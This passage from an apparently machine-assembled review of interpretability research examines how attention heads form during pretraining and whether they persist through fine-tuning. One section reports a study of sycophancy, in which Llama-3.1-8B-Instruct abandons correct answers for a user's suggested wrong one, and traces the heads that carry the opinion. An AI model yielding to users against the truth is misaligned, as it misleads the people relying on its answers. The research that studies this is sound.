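In every run, this attention rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The location was less consistent, with the highest-scoring head in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. These two steps are neighbouring checkpoints, so the timing could still differ between runs by up to about 2 billion tokens. The runs also shared their data and batch size, so the formula for induction heads would predict similar timing.

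*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) found even more variation in location. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories and a task that required recalling a code word from earlier in the text. All six runs learned the task, each with different heads. In one run, removing four heads from the first layer reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect. A finding that pretraining produces a certain type of head can therefore hold across runs even if the head's position changes.

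Rivière and Trott also checked what their score measured. In the main run of Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 appeared to link "lamb" to its modifier. In "friendly sort of lamb", one still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mostly to "of". The second head's curve may therefore show when a simpler behaviour developed, that of attending to the preceding word.

Both heads nonetheless affected how well the model distinguished word senses. Rivière and Trott replaced the heads' query and key weights with those from step 1, so that the heads attended almost as untrained ones would. The distances between the model's representations of a word in different sentences then matched human ratings less well, and the match worsened more than it did for other heads in the same layer. In a separate test that set these weights to zero, one head mattered more early in training and the other later.

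### Induction heads and attention sinks

Checkpoints can also show whether two components form together. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that give much of their attention to the first token whatever the text is about. It covers three models at up to ten checkpoints each. Pythia 1B was trained on a text collection called the Pile, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B were trained on another called DCLM. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

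Xu tested every head on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens in which a pair AB occurs once and A then occurs again. A head's score for a pattern is its attention from the second A to a target position, divided by a baseline for the other positions. For induction, the target is B, and a head qualifies if it scores at least 50. For sinks, the target is the first token, and a head qualifies if it scores at least 30 and higher than it does for other patterns.

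These thresholds are hard to translate into shares of attention. Xu defines the baseline as an even share, which would limit the ratio to 255 in a sequence of 256 tokens, but reports a sink with a ratio of 585. The actual calculation probably used a different baseline.

The table shows the first checkpoint at which each model reached three milestones, in billions of tokens.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
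|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Sinks make up 10% of all heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| Sinks make up 50% of all heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu compares the first row with the last and concludes that in the DCLM models, sinks form after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as induction heads. The evidence for this order is good in OLMo, which had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and still no sinks at 52 billion. The order is less clear in OLMoE. With the 10% milestone, the gap shrinks to a factor of two. At the first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, the model already had both induction heads and a few sinks, so either could have formed first.

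None of the three models had a sink in layer 0 or 1 at any checkpoint. Xu calls this an architectural property rather than a learned outcome, and offers a plausible reason. Layer 0 receives only the vectors of individual tokens, and a sink may be useful only after earlier layers have mixed information from several positions.

However, a score of zero before and after training doesn't establish this. Pythia 1B had no sinks in any layer after its first update, so layers 0 and 1 were no different from the rest then. Its layers 2 and 3 never acquired sinks either, although OLMo's did. The safer conclusion is that the first two layers of these three models never acquired sinks during training.

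Xu also looked for earlier signs that a head was specialising. The participation ratio measures how many directions a head's output uses across the test sequences:

PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction i. In the head that became Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head didn't yet attend to the right token at that point, and did so strongly only by 6.3 billion tokens. But a high participation ratio alone is not a sign of learning. As Xu reports in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, heads in the first layer of Pythia models start with a ratio of about 60, because random attention spreads over many positions, and the ratio then falls.

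### When a head changes its job

The number of induction heads settled early in all three models, but the set of heads kept changing. Only about a third of the heads in a model's first or final set of induction heads were in both. The ratios of OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. By contrast, the number of sinks grew, and no head that became a sink stopped being one.

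Xu tested whether the model still relied on the former induction heads by removing them and measuring how often it predicted B. In Pythia 1B, removing three such heads when they first formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, these heads had become sinks, and removing them did not lower accuracy.

One of OLMoE's early heads had started to attend to the earlier A rather than to the B after it. This is a useful step in finding B, and removing the head still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than removing random heads from the same layer did. The final model's accuracy was only 4.8% before the removal, so removing the head eliminated a large part of it.

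A falling induction score could therefore mean, among other things, that the head has left the circuit or that it has taken on another role in it. The curve looks the same in both cases, and only an intervention can distinguish them.

### Which text builds an induction head?

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* also varied the training text. It generated sequences from the statistics of real word pairs and controlled two properties of their second halves. Frequency, P(A), is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier A after it was followed by some B. Reliability, P(B), is the probability that B follows again. For 60 models with different combinations, the fitted boundary was

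P(B) = 0.156 × P(A)^−0.378

At the boundary, the predicted score of the best head is 0.5. B must follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

Reliability mattered more than frequency for whether induction heads formed. Copying the token that followed last time is a good strategy only if that token usually follows again. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though 9% of all tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases.

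In a further experiment with fully artificial languages, induction heads never formed, by the prefix-matching score, in languages where a token had no influence on the next one, even when repetition was very common and reliable. Some of these cases showed partial induction behaviour on other measures. Near the boundary between conditions where induction heads formed and conditions where they did not, a skewed distribution of token frequencies and the presence of word categories also helped them form.

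These experiments identify the kind of text that favours induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced the heads to individual training examples, using an influence function, which estimates how a score would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L is the loss on example z, f is the head's score, θ is the head's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The gradient of L shows how the example changes the weights, and the gradient of f shows how those changes affect the head's score. A positive value means that the example strengthens the head. Chen and colleagues approximated H because calculating it exactly would take too much compute.

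They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period when the heads form. Ignoring the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form faster. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. The influential examples included XML, LaTeX, program code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Examples that strengthened one induction head tended to strengthen the others too.

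No small set of examples was essential. The scores in the altered runs eventually reached similar levels, and they kept rising even when Chen and colleagues randomly ignored 95% of the examples during the critical period. The text also didn't change when the heads appeared. Influential examples were spread evenly through training, and those from before or after the critical period worked as well as those from within it. The score can therefore rise suddenly without a sudden change in the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model gradually accumulates evidence that copying is useful, until the heads form quickly.

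The two studies' findings on repetition may be compatible, though they seem to disagree. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads*, more repetition in natural text made the curve steeper but had no significant effect on its first bend. Chen and colleagues say that repetitive data speeds up formation, but a steeper curve would also produce higher scores by a given step.

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to extract patterns from the influential examples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score in all four models by 10 to 16%. In the model with 160 million parameters, patterns from the smallest model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from its own influential examples raised it only to 0.521.

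The interventions also provide evidence for the earlier claim by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads improve a model's use of context. Chen and colleagues measured this ability by how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the first 50. Ignoring influential examples weakened both the heads and this ability, and repeating them strengthened both. This is better evidence than seeing the two increase together during training, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive text could also improve the use of context by means other than induction heads.

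Their method also measures only an example's direct effect on a head's own weights, so the influence score would miss any help that text gives the later head in an induction circuit by strengthening the earlier one. For models with more than 160 million parameters, they inspected influential examples but did not retrain the models.

### Limits of a curve

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a component's appearance. Xu dates the induction circuit of Pythia 1B to about 6 billion tokens, but the main series has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. A separate measurement in the same paper, at 2.1 billion tokens, found that the best head already had a ratio of 125. If a model's first public checkpoint already contains induction heads, researchers can only say that the heads formed by that point.

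Widely spaced checkpoints also make gradual changes look sudden. Xu describes a sharp phase transition in OLMo 1B, where the share of sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, but those checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart. The share rose more steadily in OLMoE, but with a single run, this contrast could be specific to these two models.

A threshold can produce a jump even with closely spaced checkpoints. Suppose the ratios of 100 heads all rise smoothly from 25 to 35. With a threshold of 30, the number of sinks goes from 0 to 100, although each ratio has risen by only 40%. Accuracy has a similar effect. If the correct token rises from last to second among 50,257, the model has learned a great deal, but its accuracy is still zero. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads* found that accuracy rose slightly later than the attention scores and the average rank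 of the correct token. Plotting the underlying ratios or ranks avoids the problem.

A third difficulty arises when the model can't yet do the task. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits from early checkpoints are generally not meaningful for this reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* met the same problem in OLMo-2-1B. It defines the necessity of a circuit as

(accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

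The study found necessity hard to interpret because accuracy was close to chance for most of pretraining. A model that only guesses between two possible answers is right about half the time. If removing the circuit makes the model produce neither answer, accuracy falls to zero and the circuit appears necessary, even though the model never solved the task.

It also measured what share of each example's circuit consisted of components that recur across examples. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Researchers can calculate it even when accuracy is low, but components that recur while the model is guessing are not evidence of a mechanism for solving the task.

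Even an accurate date for when a component forms can be misleading if "pretraining" includes mid-training on instruction-like text. Mid-training accounts for less than 2% of Olmo 3's tokens before post-training, but the late drop in the necessity of OLMo-2-1B's John and Mary circuit shows that a short final phase can change a circuit substantially. Adding the last checkpoint before mid-training to the three-model comparison would separate components that form during mid-training from those that form earlier.

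## Are the same components found before and after fine-tuning?

To test whether components survive fine-tuning, researchers score every component in both the base model, which is the last pretraining checkpoint, and the fine-tuned model, then compare the two lists. Fine-tuning usually leaves the architecture unchanged, so head 5 of layer 12 in one model can be matched to the same head in the other. Most studies find largely the same components in both models. The significance of this result depends on how researchers measured agreement and how much the lists would have agreed anyway.

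### Three measures of agreement

Overlap counts the components that are among the k highest-scoring in both models. Correlation compares the two models' scores for every component. The distance between score distributions, usually the Wasserstein distance, compares scores of equal rank after sorting each model's scores.

An invented example with five heads shows how the measures can disagree.

| | Base model | Heads 1 and 3 exchange roles | Every score halves |
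|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Head 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Head 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Head 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Head 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Top two shared with the base model | | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Correlation with the base model | | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Wasserstein distance from the base model | | 0 | 0.16 |

If two heads exchange roles, the sorted scores don't change, so the distance is zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests wouldn't detect the exchange either, because they also don't take into account which head a score belongs to. If every score halves, overlap and correlation are still perfect, even though each head is half as strong.

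The choice of measure therefore depends on the claim. The distance can support the claim that the fine-tuned model still has as many heads of a certain type, with similar scores. Only overlap or correlation can support the claim that they are the same heads. For a claim about strength, the researcher needs the scores themselves or the slope of a regression of the fine-tuned scores on the base ones. The slope b and the correlation r are related by

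b = r × (s_tuned / s_base)

where s is the standard deviation of each model's scores. A correlation near 1 with a slope of 2 would mean that the same heads do the job in the same order, with effects twice as large.

### The heads that carry a user's opinion

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model that can answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer after the user suggests it. Its comparison reports overlap, correlation and slope for the same heads. The team, which is not the one that traced induction heads to training examples, started with 2,476 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering. They analysed only those that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the prompt included a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

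They then patched each head's output at the last token from the prompt without the opinion into the prompt with it. A head's score is the share of the shift that this undoes:

(Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

where Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the suggested one. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. In a further condition, no opinion was present, but the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one were swapped. Heads that matter there help to retrieve the answer, whatever it is.

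In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some heads in layers 0 to 16 mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, while heads from layer 17 onwards mattered whether or not it did. Patching just four of the early heads reduced the share of questions on which the model gave in to the opinion from 100% to 13.5%.

To test whether post-training had created these heads, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model. It has no chat format and no convention about who "I" refers to, so they gave it plain text that stated the wrong answer as a fact: "The answer is (B)." The instruction-tuned model received the same wording inside its chat format.

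| | Opinion heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of scores | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, tuned on base | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average score of the ten strongest, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average score of the ten strongest, tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

They conclude that post-training did not build the mechanism from scratch. It left answer retrieval almost unchanged and amplified the heads that carry the opinion. The slope of 1.33 understates the increase, because a weak correlation lowers the slope. Dividing each slope by its correlation gives the ratio of the standard deviations of the heads' effects after and before post-training, which is 1.96 for the early heads and 1.05 for the late ones.

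The way the heads were selected and the chat format may also explain part of this increase. The ten opinion heads in the last two rows were chosen as the strongest in the tuned model, which probably inflates their scores there. The nearly equal averages for answer retrieval suggest that this effect is small, but it could be larger for the opinion heads, whose scores agree less well between the models. The chat format is a more serious problem because only the tuned model received it. Even with the same weights, a model might rely more on these heads when a prompt marks the opinion as coming from a user. Running the tuned model on plain text, or copying the heads' weights from one model to the other, would help separate the effect of the format from that of fine-tuning.

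### How much overlap should we expect?

Two lists of k heads chosen at random from N heads would share k²/N heads on average. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so two lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads by chance. But the heads for one function are often close together. The opinion heads all come from layers 0 to 16, which contain 544 heads, and choosing only from those layers raises the expected overlap to 0.18. If both lists came from the same six layers, with 192 heads, it would be 0.52. Even then, the chance of sharing seven or more heads would be below one in 100 million.

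Correlations need a similar correction. If middle-layer heads score higher than other heads in both models, the scores will correlate even if no individual head has kept its role. A researcher can check for this by shuffling the scores within each layer and recalculating the correlation.

However, a better-than-chance result proves very little here, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Before the first update, the two models share all ten heads and the correlation is 1, and both measures will still be close to those values after a few small updates. The calculation above applies to two models with no common history, so a tiny p-value mostly confirms that one model came from the other.

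A more useful comparison is the overlap between two rankings of the same model. The researcher splits the prompts into two sets, ranks the base model's heads on each, and counts how many of the top ten appear in both rankings. Suppose the base and tuned models share seven of their top ten heads. If the two base-model rankings also share only seven, the overlap between models is no evidence of change. If they share all ten, fine-tuning has probably replaced three.

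Chen and colleagues provide a rough version of this yardstick, because they also compared the instruction-tuned model with itself when the user expressed an opinion in different ways. The first three rows of the table compare other conditions with the original one, in which the user stated the letter of the wrong answer in the same message as the question. The last row compares two kinds of second message, one that only expresses doubt and one that suggests a wrong answer.

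| Condition | Shared among the ten strongest | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions without answer letters | 8 | 0.85 |
| Opinion in a second message, after the model's answer | 8 | 0.73 |
| Opinion that describes the answer without naming it | 8 | 0.86 |
| "Are you sure?" in a second message, compared with a suggested answer there | 4 | 0.27 |

The base and tuned models share seven of their ten opinion heads, with a correlation of 0.68. Agreement is only slightly higher when the same weights are tested in two prompt formats, and it is much lower when the user expresses doubt without suggesting an answer. It is therefore unclear whether fine-tuning replaced as many as three heads. These same-weights comparisons are an inexact baseline because they change the task as well as the questions, and new questions in the same format would probably give higher agreement. But the comparison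 between base and tuned models also changed the format, so its agreement should also be lower than new questions alone would give.

Measurement noise also limits correlations. If R_base and R_tuned are the correlations of each model's scores with its own scores on new prompts, the correlation between the models is approximately

r_observed = r_true × √(R_base × R_tuned)

Suppose each model's scores correlate at 0.80 when measured twice. Then we should expect a correlation of at most 0.80 between the two models, even if fine-tuning changed nothing, and an observed 0.68 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.85. For answer retrieval, the observed correlation is 0.96, so the scores can have changed little, however noisy the measurements are.

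### Where does a list end?

If a search only ranks components, the size of the resulting circuit is arbitrary. An early and influential comparison of circuits before and after fine-tuning illustrates this difficulty. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of objects. The text states which object is in each of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and the model must complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They compared the base model, Llama-7B, with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both trained on arithmetic.

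"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" identifies a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, divided into four groups. It then tests the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output.

| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only Llama-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|
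| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of 0.01 or less. The old circuit therefore still works in the fine-tuned models. In the two arithmetic models, it is more accurate than the full Llama-7B model and accounts for 88 or 89% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

Prakash and colleagues also searched for a circuit in Goat-7B from scratch. It had 175 heads in the same four groups.

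| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the object | 40 | 68 | 27 |
| Pass on its position | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Detect its position | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Read the structure of the text | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 |

The 54 shared entries make up 75% of Llama-7B's circuit, 31% of Goat-7B's, and 28% of all entries that appear in either circuit. Heads that belong to more than one group count more than once. About four shared entries would be expected by chance. A report that gives a single percentage should say what it is a percentage of, particularly when one circuit has more than twice as many entries as the other.

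Prakash and colleagues interpret the larger circuit in Goat-7B as a sign that fine-tuning added components, but part of the difference in size reflects how many heads they chose to keep. Their search method only ranks heads, so they had to set the number themselves. They kept 90 in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat-7B, then removed those that contributed little, which left 72 and 175.

Another of their results suggests that many of the heads fine-tuning supposedly inserted could already help with the task in the base model. When they kept only Goat-7B's circuit in Llama-7B, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for Llama-7B's own circuit. Both tests replace all heads outside the circuit with averages, so the gain must come from the difference between the two sets of heads. This result fits the paper's title better than the claim about insertion does. The study covers one task and one base model, and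 post-training has since become much longer, so the result may not apply to current chat models.

A fixed threshold creates a similar problem. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, describe heads whose output names the task the model is performing. They multiplied each head's output by the matrix that normally converts the residual stream into logits, and looked at the ten tokens with the highest values. For "The capital city of Japan is", one head's top tokens include "cities" and "towns". They call a head a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of prompts, its top ten tokens include at least one word from a prepared list for the task.

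They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 17 tasks, such as finding antonyms, translating words and naming a product's maker. All three base models had lexical task heads, which largely overlapped with those of the tuned models, but the base models had fewer for most tasks. Activating the heads corrected failed prompts about as well in the base models as in the tuned ones.

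The lower counts don't necessarily mean that fine-tuning created new heads. A head that names the task in 9% of prompts before fine-tuning and 11% afterwards would cross the threshold and count as new, despite hardly changing. Yang and colleagues also found that, within the tuned Llama model, more of these heads were active in prompts that the model answered correctly. A model that does the tasks better could therefore have more heads above the threshold without any change in what the heads can do. Comparing each head's percentage before and after fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

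A head's location also doesn't determine what it contributes. In the tuned Llama model, head 25 of layer 16 produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a manufacturer. Two models could share this head but use it for different tasks. The causal test makes this less likely for lexical task heads as a group, because the base model's heads have the expected effect on the answers.

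### Stronger by one measure, weaker by another

Even if a component exists in both models, whether fine-tuning strengthened it can depend on the unit of measurement. One example is the backup neurons in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which four models have both before and after instruction tuning. The models judged whether a factual statement was true or false. In the tuned models, one or two core neurons account for more than half of the verdict. The study gradually moved the core neurons' activations towards and beyond the values they take for the opposite statement. At each step, it measured how much each later neuron added to the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

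In the intact Gemma model, for instance, one neuron that opposes the verdict contributed −1.02 before instruction tuning and −2.20 after. Under the strongest intervention on the core neurons, its contribution rose to 3.79 in the base model and 3.97 in the tuned one. The next table gives the contribution of one neuron per model under that intervention, along with the share of the lost margin that the main backups restored.

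| Model | Contribution, base | Contribution, tuned | Share restored, base | Share restored, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.79 | 3.97 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.15 | 8.74 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.65 | 3.00 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

After instruction tuning, the backup neurons' contributions rose but their shares fell, because the whole verdict strengthened more than they did. In Mistral, the verdict became about seven times stronger while the backup neuron's contribution less than doubled, so the neuron now makes up for a smaller part of what the intervention removes. The share is more useful for predicting how well the model would withstand the loss of its core neurons, and the contribution is the better measure of how much the backup neuron itself moves the logits.

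The study selected neurons by the vocabulary they promote or suppress, and for this comparison used only those that acted as backups in the tuned model. Finding them again in the base model is good evidence that they predate instruction tuning. However, the comparison would miss any neuron that served as a backup only in the base model.

### Similar scores, different tolerance for removal

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* makes the broadest comparison of score distributions, covering 14 models that include four base models and six fine-tuned versions of them. On all 12 head scores, such as the size of a head's output, a fine-tuned model's distribution was closest to its base model's, as measured by Wasserstein distance. For OLMo-2-7B, this held after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The study concludes that fine-tuning causes little or no change in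 attention behaviour.

The evidence on the distributions is consistent. But the distance between them would also be small if heads had exchanged roles, and a model can be the closest of 14 without lying within an equivalence margin set in advance. The distributions also depend on the input. On educational web pages, a few heads of Qwen2.5-7B give more than 80% of their attention to the first token. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, practically none do, possibly because those prompts are longer. It would therefore be useful to compare the distance between models with the distance between two samples of text for the same model.

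The same study also measured the largest share of heads that could be removed from each model while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. For each question, it set to zero the heads whose scores marked them as inactive. The table gives this share on MMLU and two tests of common sense, using the best of the 11 scores other than plain attention to the first token.

| Models | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
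|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, base → SFT | 8% → 19% | 23% → 20% | 16% → 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base → instruct | 17% → 11% | 18% → 25% | 17% → 12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base → instruct | 8% → 13% | 17% → 26% | 12% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → instruct | 8% → 6% | 29% → 11% | 16% → 8% |

On MMLU, the removable share more than doubled from the base OLMo-2-7B model to the SFT model, and it stayed at 20 to 21% after the later training stages. Yet the distributions of head scores were nearly the same before and after SFT.

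These two results are compatible, because a head's score describes the head, while the effect of removing it also depends on the rest of the network. Suppose removing some heads lowers the correct answer's lead over the next one by 0.3. If the lead was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, removing the heads makes the original model answer incorrectly but not the fine-tuned one, even if the heads have not changed. Fine-tuning could also have taught later layers to rely on other heads.

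The study selects heads separately for each question, so 19% doesn't correspond to a fixed set of 194 idle heads, and the increase doesn't mean that SFT switched off a tenth of the model's heads. The share fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the increase isn't a general effect of fine-tuning. Even for OLMo-2-7B, the increase hardly appears on the other two tests.

The measurement is also coarse. The study tried seven thresholds per score, intended to remove from 0 to 30% of heads in steps of 5 percentage points. The change from 8 to 19% is about two steps, and a small difference in accuracy near the 1% limit can move a model by a whole step. The best score also differed between models and tests, so some of the changes in the table are between results obtained with different scores.

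### Fine-tuning from random weights

All these comparisons start from a base model, so they can't show which components the fine-tuning data would have produced without pretraining. Testing that requires fine-tuning a network from random weights. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* did this and also compared attention heads directly. For each of BERT's 144 heads, it calculated the cosine similarity between the attention weights on the same sentences before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most on six of seven language tasks.

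This measure is stricter than comparing one score per head, because it uses the attention from every token to every other. The study infers that the last two layers encode the task-specific features responsible for the improvement, while earlier layers hold more basic information from pretraining. The location of the changes alone doesn't establish this, because a small change in an early layer could matter more than a large one near the output, and later layers can change their attention only because their input has changed.

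The study then fine-tuned BERT from random weights on the same tasks. The table shows accuracy on six of them.

| Task | Random weights, fine-tuned | Pretrained, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 61.0% | 78.6% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 68.3% | 82.3% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 63.2% | 78.6% |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 52.7% | 64.6% |
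| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 49.5% | 84.4% |

Several scores in the middle column look like those of a network that learned nothing. On paraphrases, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.2%. A model that called every pair a paraphrase and was right 68.3% of the time would get the same score. On duplicate questions, F1 was zero, so the network never correctly identified a duplicate. On RTE and QNLI, which each have two possible answers, accuracy was close to one half. The network clearly learned something from the fine-tuning data only on sentiment and MNLI, which has three possible answers.

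A head's absence from a network that never learned the task is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning data could have produced it. Comparing the two networks' heads would therefore be most informative on sentiment and MNLI. The researcher could not match heads by number, however, because head 5 of layer 12 in a network trained from other random weights shares only its position with head 5 of layer 12 in the first network. Overlap and correlation would then have no clear meaning. The distance between distributions would still be meaningful because it ignores which head is which, but similar distributions would not establish that the circuits are the same. Lin's two copies of GPT-2 relied on heads in different layers, a difference that a distribution over all heads could easily hide.

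## Does moving parts between models show which stage is responsible?

A base model and its fine-tuned version can share the attention heads that produce a behaviour and yet behave very differently. Suppose the same ten heads carry a user's opinion to the answer in both models, but the base model adopts the opinion on 20% of questions and the fine-tuned model on 80%. Fine-tuning may have changed the heads' weights, the earlier layers that supply their inputs, or the later layers that use their outputs. The list of shared heads would be the same in all three cases.

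Researchers can test these possibilities with a transplant. They copy one part of a donor model into the same position in a recipient and measure how much of the difference in behaviour moves with it:

M = (S_modified − S_recipient) / (S_donor − S_recipient)

where S is the score for the behaviour. If copying the heads into the base model raised its rate from 20 to 65%, M would be 45/60, or 0.75. An M of 0 means that nothing moved.

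### Weights, outputs and attention patterns

If researchers copy a head's weights, the head computes a new output from the recipient's activations. If they copy the head's output, they also include the effects of the donor's earlier layers, so a change in behaviour doesn't show that the head itself differs between the models. If they copy only the attention pattern, the attention weights Aᵢⱼ, they change which positions the head reads from, but the information it reads still comes from the recipient.

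Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, copied weights between two checkpoints of the same pretraining run. Early in training, Pythia models tend to prefer the wrong name in the John and Mary task. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters chose the right name over the wrong one only 32% of the time. In the final model, one head strongly lowers the logit of the repeated name, but at step 2,000 that head did almost nothing. When Dahiya and Blondin gave the early model the head's final weights, it chose the right name 69% of the time. Measured by the difference between the two names' logits, M was 0.35 for this model, 0.68 for the model with 410 million parameters, and 0.41 for the one with 1 billion.

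Copying eight random heads gave values between −0.05 and 0.11. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36%, so training had changed what the head computes as well as the strength of its output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced this head's output with an average, the final models still chose the right name 78 to 99% of the time. A part can therefore change behaviour a lot in one model without being essential in the other.

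A large M, with controls near zero, shows that the donor's part can produce much of the difference in this recipient. An M near zero is harder to interpret, because the copied head was not trained with the recipient's other layers. The head may produce the difference only with an input that the recipient lacks, or the recipient's later layers may not use its output.

### An induction circuit in a random network

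An experiment by Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, shows that a head's inputs matter. They trained a 12-layer donor model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English. They then replaced its tokenizer, token vectors and output matrix with new ones and trained it again on other English text. After 30 million words, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 71, compared with about 90 for a model started from random weights.

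To find out which parts of the donor produced this advantage, they copied some of its parts into a random model before the second round of training. In the reverse test, they re-randomised the same parts of the donor and kept the rest. The table shows how much of the donor's full advantage remained after 30 million words. The six circuit heads are two previous-token heads and four induction heads.

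| Parts | Copied into a random model | Randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| Six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| Layer 0 and the six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 97% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

Copying the six heads together with layer 0 brought the total to 79%. Copying the heads alone gave only 15%, which might have led a researcher to conclude that they hardly matter. A previous-token head has to attend by position, regardless of the words. In the donor, it does this by reading a constant vector that the layer 0 MLP writes at every position. When Fittschen and colleagues set that MLP's output to zero, the main previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but when they replaced the output with its average, the score was 1.00.

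The 79% is not entirely due to the circuit, because six random heads from the same layers also added 23 points to what layer 0 achieved alone. The copied weights could also have contained knowledge of English. Fittschen and colleagues therefore built the circuit by hand, using statistics measured on the donor but none of its weights. A random model with this circuit gained 102% of the donor's advantage, so the circuit's function is enough to explain the benefit.

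The benefit faded with further training. The donor's perplexity was 45% lower than the random model's after 10 million words, 21% lower after 30 million, and less than 1% lower after 300 million, which is within the variation between seeds. The random model meanwhile formed its own induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words. The formula for when induction heads begin to form gives about 27 million words for these batches, which agrees well with this result.

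How much a transplant helps therefore depends on how long the recipient trains afterwards. After 300 million words, a researcher would find almost no benefit from the first stage, even though the donor's induction heads came from that stage. The donor's heads also kept their positions during further training. Three runs from one donor ended with nearly the same induction heads, and the heads common to all three were exactly those from the first stage. Three runs from one random network had no induction heads in common.

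A second donor, trained on strings of brackets, had no induction heads to transfer. The model that received its parts had a much smaller early advantage, but it still had a 3% lead after 300 million words. The study doesn't identify the mechanism behind that lead.

### Four misleading cues and eight heads

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used transplants to study post-training. They asked why a model that can answer a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option when the prompt points to it. They used four kinds of cue:

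- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B";
- an invented answer that the model supposedly gave earlier;
- a fact that concerns one of the wrong options but has no bearing on the question;
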